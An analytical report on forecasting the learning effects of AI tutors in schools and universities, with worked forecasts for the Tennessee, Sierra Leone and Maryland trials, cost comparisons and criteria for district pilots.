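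Walker and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that it was still substantially uncertain which students benefit most from AI and whether it reduces or reinforces inequality. In one trial they list, with university students in Germany and the Netherlands, access to ChatGPT while learning Python had no overall effect but widened the gap between students with more and less prior knowledge. In another, with 179 American undergraduates, neither grades nor prior knowledge affected how much students gained from ChatGPT, but those more skilled at working with AI gained more.

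### Software for poorer students and teachers for richer ones

The argument that AI tutors will reduce inequality is that students with the least help now have the most to gain. A chatbot adds little for a family that already pays for a human tutor, but it gives some help to a family that can't afford one. Schools with weak teaching also have the most room to improve, and results from Delhi, Uttar Pradesh and Sierra Leone show that software can raise their average scores. If AI tutors spread mainly to these schools, they could narrow the gap between poor and rich schools even while widening gaps within classrooms.

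Others fear that schools short of money will replace teachers with AI tutors, while richer schools keep their teachers and add the software. Every student would officially have a tutor, but those at the poorer schools would lack an adult who notices when they stop trying.

Whether the fear is justified depends on what the software replaces. Suppose a well-run AI program raises mathematics scores by 0.12 SD, the starting estimate for scheduled practice with good support. A district with no tutoring would gain the full 0.12 SD, but if a district paid for the software by cancelling a human program that raised scores by 0.25 SD, scores would fall by 0.13 SD among the students who had been tutored. That district might still save enough money to call the change a success. If poorer districts made that swap and richer ones did not, the gap would grow by 0.13 SD.

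Technology has sometimes replaced people without lowering scores. Khan Academy replaced some small-group teaching in Tennessee, and televised lessons replaced specialist teachers in Mexico's *telesecundarias*. The few mathematics trials in which AI replaced a teacher also found no loss on average, but they did not test the effect of several years of schooling with fewer adults.

The successful programs in Tennessee, Mexico and India all had an adult in the room to keep students working. The fear is therefore best supported where a school buys the software without providing a supervisor. Weaker students would probably lose most, since they were the least likely to seek out optional tutoring. Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring* similarly argues from the study of optional tutoring that making a resource available is not the same as giving students access to it. It adds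 that intensive tutoring, though harder to run, has done most for struggling students.

Adults can also direct help to the students who need it. Walker and colleagues describe a 2018 trial in which eight teachers wore smart glasses during class that showed how each student was doing with an intelligent tutoring system. The teachers turned their attention to struggling students, and the gap between students with stronger and weaker earlier results narrowed. The trial covered only 286 students and one hour of work with the software, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate the effect over a year.

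AI tools for teachers and tutors can widen or narrow the gap between students of stronger and weaker staff. In a semester-long trial in Turkey with 193 teachers, a general AI assistant for planning lessons and writing materials did not change average exam scores, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. Most teachers used what the assistant wrote with little revision. Tutor CoPilot helped the students of weaker tutors most, perhaps because it offered specific suggestions when a tutor needed them. If schools in poorer areas have less experienced staff, the choice between these kinds of tool could affect inequality as much as any chatbot for students.

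No known trial has tracked staffing in richer and poorer schools for several years as they adopted AI tutors. Until one does, national forecasts have to rest on assumptions about budgets. A reasonable forecast is that optional AI tutors will slightly widen gaps between stronger and weaker students, because average use will be low and the gains small. Where schools supervise regular practice at each student's level, all groups should gain, with little change in the gap. Narrowing the gap would take more, such as extra time for students who are behind or a teacher who uses the program's reports to help those students first.

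To see which of these it is heading for, a district checking average use after six weeks can divide its students into thirds by starting score and compare the average minutes and skills mastered in each third. If the bottom third is practising as long as the top third but mastering half as many skills, those students need easier starting points, more time, or a person to sit with them, rather than more reminders to log in.

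## Three worked forecasts and how to revise them

Before buying an AI tutor, a school or university can forecast its impact by combining a starting estimate, corrections and expected hours. The three forecasts below use only evidence about older technology and facts the buyers knew in advance, such as the timetable. Each corresponds to a trial of an AI tutor, which gives a rough check on the method.

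Every forecast has a central figure and an 80 percent range, which should contain the true effect four times out of five. If the true effects of similar programs follow a bell curve, the range extends 1.28 standard deviations of that spread on each side of the central figure. A trial's reported result also varies by chance, so it needs a wider range:

range for the reported result = central figure ± 1.28 × √(spread² + standard error²)

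### Scheduled mathematics practice in Tennessee

The Tennessee district planned compulsory daily Khan Academy sessions, led by a teacher, for students who were behind in mathematics. The starting estimate for scheduled practice with good support is 0.12 SD, which needs no correction for test choice, sponsor or scale.

The forecast does need a correction for what the comparison students did. Oreopoulos and Low report that four of the 18 schools used no practice software in the comparison sessions, four used only software, and ten used a mixture. If switching to Khan Academy brings the full gain in schools without software, half the gain in mixed schools and none in software-only schools, the average is (4 + 5 + 0)/18, or half the full gain. This lowers the forecast to 0.06 SD.

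Calculating from expected hours of practice gives nearly the same figure. If students practise for the 30 minutes a week that Khan Academy recommends, and holidays and tests leave 24 weeks for practice, they reach 12 hours. Eames and colleagues found a return of 0.0047 SD per hour without an AI tutor, so 12 hours would produce a gain of 0.056 SD. The central forecast is therefore 0.06 SD. The plausible range around the starting estimate implies a spread of about 0.06, so the 80 percent range is −0.02 to 0.14 SD.

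The trial found a gain of 0.062 SD a year, almost exactly as forecast, but only because two errors cancelled out. Students averaged 5.7 hours in the first year and 10.8 in the second, both below the 12 expected, but they gained 0.0072 SD per hour instead of the expected 0.0047. With the correct hours and the same expected gain per hour, the forecast would have been about 0.04 SD.

### Teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone

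Where ordinary teaching is weak and software matches each student's level, the starting estimate is 0.20 SD for a school year. Google asked teachers in Sierra Leone to set aside 12 hours for Gemini over eight weeks. Schools usually lose some planned sessions, so a cautious forecaster would expect about 9 hours. The closest precedent, a supervised Khan Academy program in India studied by Oreopoulos and colleagues, added about 21 hours of practice. Scaling the starting estimate by hours gives 0.20 × 9/21, or 0.09 SD. Using the Indian program's gain of 0.021 SD per hour would give 0.19 SD, but that program was unusually successful and had a full-time supervisor in every school.

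The next correction raises the forecast because the aim is to predict this trial's reported result, and half the questions on its test covered topics from those eight weeks. Effects are roughly twice as large on narrow tests as on broad ones, so this one might show 1.5 times the broad effect, or 0.13 SD. This correction would not apply to a ministry forecasting results on a national exam. The spread is set at 0.12 because there is less evidence for such schools, which gives an 80 percent range of −0.02 to 0.28 SD.

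The trial reported a gain of 0.258 SD, which is inside the forecast range but about twice the central figure. Most of the error came from assuming too few hours. Classes averaged about 15 hours, and the same calculation with that number gives 0.21 SD. The forecast gain per hour was 0.014 SD, close to the 0.016 that *Teaching with Gemini* estimates (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.031).

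Google's team was surprised too. It had expected modest use because voluntary take-up of new tools often stays around 5 percent, but 69 percent of students reached the full 12 hours, and some classes used Gemini for more than twice that long. Voluntary take-up was the wrong basis for predicting use in lessons that a teacher led and a school monitor supported.

### An optional chatbot at the University of Maryland

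Maryland's assistant assigned no work and responded only when students asked it something, so the estimate of 0.30 SD for university practice software doesn't apply. The forecast should start near zero.

Trials of an older chatbot suggest a small gain. *Let's Chat* (Meyer, Page and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials at Georgia State University between 2021 and 2023, with 2,483 students in two large online courses. The chatbot matched students' questions to prewritten answers and passed the ones it couldn't match to a teaching assistant. It raised the share of students earning an A or B by 4 percentage points, from 61 percent, but did not significantly change the average numerical grade.

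If grades follow a bell curve, those 4 points equal about 0.11 SD. But the chatbot also texted students two or three times a week about deadlines and missing work, and students who got the texts were more likely to attend tutoring. An assistant that only answers questions would probably provide little of that benefit.

The best guide to expected use is the optional online tutoring that 19 percent of American students tried without special encouragement. If 20 percent of Maryland's students used the assistant for an hour each, average use across all students would be 0.2 hours. If those users gained 0.10 SD, the average effect across all students would be 0.02 SD. With a spread of 0.10 SD around that estimate, the 80 percent range is −0.11 to 0.15 SD.

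About 15 percent of students opened the assistant, which was close to the forecast. The grade forecast was wrong, because Liu and colleagues found a loss of 0.29 SD across all courses, outside even the wider range forecast for a reported result. Differences between instructors may explain much of that loss.

A newer trial suggests that universities can do much better when instructors design the AI themselves. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, scores rose by 0.32 SD at the student level (standard error 0.13), mostly on supervised paper exams. That is close to the 0.30 SD starting estimate for software that is part of a course. A university should therefore find out whether instructors will build the AI into their teaching before choosing a starting estimate.

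### Why three checks prove little

| Case | Expected hours | Central forecast | 80 percent range for the true effect | 80 percent range for the reported result | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics practice, Tennessee | 12 | 0.06 SD | −0.02 to 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.15 | 0.062 SD |
| Teacher-led lessons, Sierra Leone | 9 | 0.13 SD | −0.02 to 0.28 | −0.08 to 0.34 | 0.258 SD |
| Optional chatbot, Maryland | 0.2 | 0.02 SD | −0.11 to 0.15 | −0.22 to 0.26 | −0.29 SD |

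Two of the three results fell inside the range forecast for a reported result, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the method. A forecaster with perfectly calibrated ranges would miss at least once in three tries 49 percent of the time, and one whose ranges contain the answer only half the time would still get two or more right 50 percent of the time.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, because anyone who knows the results can choose corrections that lead to them, even without meaning to. Other defensible choices would have changed the forecasts. Without the correction for comparison software, the Tennessee forecast would have been 0.12 SD. With the average use in ordinary classrooms, 6.6 hours, it would have been 0.03 SD. For Sierra Leone, applying the Indian return to the full 12 hours and adjusting for the test would have given 0.38 SD. Some of the evidence also came too late for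 a real forecast, because the studies of Khan Academy without AI appeared in 2026, after the Tennessee trial had begun.

Writing down forecasts before the results come out is a fairer test. The August 2026 paper doesn't include scores on Tennessee's state exam, so those can still be forecast. Khan Academy doesn't use that exam to choose exercises, so the second-year gain on it may be slightly smaller than the 0.084 SD gain on the district's own test. A reasonable forecast is 0.06 SD, with an 80 percent chance that the reported result falls between −0.01 and 0.13. Google is running similar trials of Gemini in other countries, which will allow more such tests.

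### What a small gain costs

A gain of 0.06 SD moves a median student up about two percentile points. Whether that is worth buying depends on the price:

gain per $100 = 100 × effect / cost per student

In Tennessee the license cost about $15 per student per year, and the district was already paying staff to run the sessions. Intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars per student. For comparison, the table includes Saga's Chicago program and its effects on the students who took part. The middle row is an invented case in which a school has to hire someone at $40 an hour to supervise eight students for 60 hours a year, which adds $300 per student.

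| Program | Gain | Cost per student | Gain per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, staff already in place | 0.062 SD | $15 | 0.41 SD |
| The same, with a newly hired supervisor | 0.062 SD | $315 | 0.02 SD |
| Saga's daily tutoring | 0.16 to 0.37 SD | $3,500 to $4,300 | 0.004 to 0.011 SD |

The software gives more learning per dollar in both rows, but paying for supervision removes most of its advantage. At the $99 a year that von Hippel gives for Khanmigo in 2024, the figure in the first row would fall to 0.06 SD per $100. The data are compatible with anything from no gain to about twice the estimated gain.

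Gain per $100 is useful for comparing programs, but scores don't keep rising at that rate as a school spends more. A district that spent $100 per student on licenses would not raise scores by 0.41 SD, because a second license for the same student adds nothing.

Small effects can still be worth buying because they can reach so many students. With $150,000, a district could buy licenses for 10,000 students or tutor about 40. At 0.062 SD per student, the gains from the licenses would total 620 SD. If tutoring raised each student's scores by a third of a standard deviation, its gains would total about 13 SD. But 0.062 SD will do little for a student three years behind, so a district that most wants to help such students might reasonably prefer tutors. Oreopoulos and Low also say their results don't justify replacing tutors or teachers, since human tutoring teaches each student more in a year.

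The 0.41 SD is the return on the whole program, but a district that already uses Khan Academy without the AI would gain only what the AI adds. If that is 0.01 SD a year, as a hopeful reading of the NUMI experiment suggests, a $15 license buys 0.07 SD per $100. That would still be a better return than tutoring, but the AI could add nothing.

### The case for larger effects

AI tutors are improving while researchers test them. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the trial in Sierra Leone. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, point out that a tool may have changed by the time researchers publish their findings. If newer models teach better, published trials will understate how well the tutors schools can buy today teach.

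Some evidence suggests that AI tutors can already match human tutors while a student is working with them. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and reports equivalent gains from both kinds of tutoring on material from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Both kinds of tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the final one. The researchers added new AI tutors as they became available, so the study could also test whether newer models teach better.

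New features may also increase use. Goblins, the mathematics tutor in Arizona, speaks with students in English, Spanish and six other languages. Barshay reports that it seemed to interest some students who often don't engage with software, including students with disabilities and English learners. A tutor that keeps a record of a student's earlier difficulties could also save the student from having to explain them, which many struggling students find hard.

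Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, which is another reason to expect more. In 2021, they predicted that the best model would solve about 13 percent of the problems in MATH, a test of competition mathematics, by mid-2022. The best model by then solved about 50 percent.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. Even so, experts' record is a good reason to doubt them when they say that a language model will not be able to do something within three years.

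### The case against

These forecasts were about what models can do. Learning also depends on what students and schools do, and that has limited results more than software quality has. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student, but that "most students don't use it that way." In the second year in Tennessee, students still in the sessions raised their weekly practice from 42 to 48 minutes, but their conversations with Khanmigo stayed at about 2.6 a week.

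A better model also does not add time to the school day or help a child who never logs in. In the reading trials by Robinson and colleagues, nearly half of the children working alone never logged in.

The comparison group is changing too. Barnard and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the research organization RAND in which 54 percent of American middle and high school students said they used AI for school. When general chatbots improve, students without an official tutor also benefit, so the official tutor's measured advantage could stay the same or shrink even if all students learn more.

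The benefit may also wear off. In the second year in Tennessee, students new to the program gained 0.219 SD, compared with 0.093 SD for those in their second year of it. But the second group was small and included only students who were still behind after a year, so the difference may be due to chance or selection.

### A forecast for 2029

The table gives four possible outcomes for a district that runs mathematics practice as Tennessee did. The starting point is about 9 hours of practice a year at the Tennessee return per hour. Better teaching raises that return by half, and greater use raises the hours to 15. The probabilities are judgments.

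| Outcome by 2029 | Hours a year | Gain per hour | Effect | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 9 | 0.0072 SD | 0.06 SD | 45% |
| Better teaching only | 9 | 0.0108 SD | 0.10 SD | 25% |
| More use only | 15 | 0.0072 SD | 0.11 SD | 20% |
| Both | 15 | 0.0108 SD | 0.16 SD | 10% |

The probability-weighted average is 0.09 SD. Adding the usual spread between programs gives an 80 percent range of about 0 to 0.18 SD. An optimist who puts the chance of both improvements at 40 percent, and lowers the other probabilities to match, would forecast about 0.12 SD. A forecaster who expects a third of a standard deviation would have to believe that use or teaching will improve far more than in any row of the table.

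### When to revise, and by how much

Good revision rules specify in advance what would change a forecast. The table applies such rules to a forecast of 0.06 SD with a spread of 0.06, using the shrinkage formula for new trials.

| New evidence | Revised forecast |
|---|---|
| After six weeks, average use is a third of the plan | 0.02 SD |
| A large independent trial of a similar program finds 0.15 SD on a broad test, with a standard error of 0.05 | 0.11 SD |
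| Two such trials both find 0.15 SD | 0.13 SD |
| Two such trials both find no effect | 0.02 SD |
| A developer's small trial finds 0.37 SD on its own test, with a standard error of 0.15 | 0.07 SD |
| Students start replying to the tutor after half their mistakes, up from 17 percent | 0.07 SD |
| A new model gets higher benchmark scores or student ratings | No change |

A forecaster first subtracts 0.22 SD from the result of the developer's trial to adjust for the test, which leaves 0.15 SD. Because the trial is so small, the forecaster then moves the forecast only about 14 percent of the way to 0.15 SD.

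The rule about replies is the least certain. If talking to the tutor doubled what students learn from an exercise session, replies in another third of sessions would add about 0.02 SD. No trial has shown such a doubling, so the table adds only half as much. Khan Academy's redesigned tutor will provide the first useful evidence.

A higher benchmark score is a reason to test the new version, and perhaps to raise the top of the forecast range slightly. It should not change the central estimate until students who use the new version do better when working without help.

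Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a trial finds a larger gain because students practised more, that gain already includes the effect of the extra practice, so adding a separate increase for greater use would overstate the impact.

If two or three large trials of AI tutors find gains of 0.15 SD or more in ordinary American classrooms, practice software will no longer be the best reference class. Forecasters should then start from the results of those trials and use the record of older technology mainly to predict how much AI tutors will be used.

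### What to require in a pilot

A district's pilot can measure use well but is usually too small to measure learning. The Tennessee trial covered 53 grade groups over two years and still could not clearly distinguish a gain of 0.062 SD from zero. It would have needed about two and a half times as many groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain that size. A pilot of ten classes can reveal very low use or serious harm, but a district that wants to measure a small gain should pool its results with other districts.

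Before agreeing to a pilot, a buyer should require:

- A lottery to choose which classes or grades get the tutor. The others should spend the same time on the practice software the school already has, without the AI.
- The timetable, staffing and devices that the school could afford for every student. If the maker sends helpers during the pilot, the contract should provide them afterwards too.
- Weekly figures for average minutes per student offered the tutor, including those who never log in, with separate figures for students who started with low, middle and high scores.
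- A test that the maker did not write and that students take without AI, followed by a second one at least a month later.
- A dated record of every change to the model, its instructions or the way it offers help, so that the school knows which version it tested.
- A record of what students stop doing. In Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions, which grades alone would not reveal.
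- The full price for the following year, including devices, training and supervision.
- A written forecast and a rule for deciding what to do next, both agreed before the pilot starts.

For example, a district might forecast 30 minutes of practice a week and a gain of 0.06 SD. It could agree to stop if average use is still below 10 minutes after six weeks and the school can't fix the cause. It could agree to expand if use stays above 25 minutes, the weakest third of students practise as much as the rest, and the unaided test shows no sign of serious harm. If use falls between those limits, the district could extend the pilot for one term and name someone to make sure the sessions take place.
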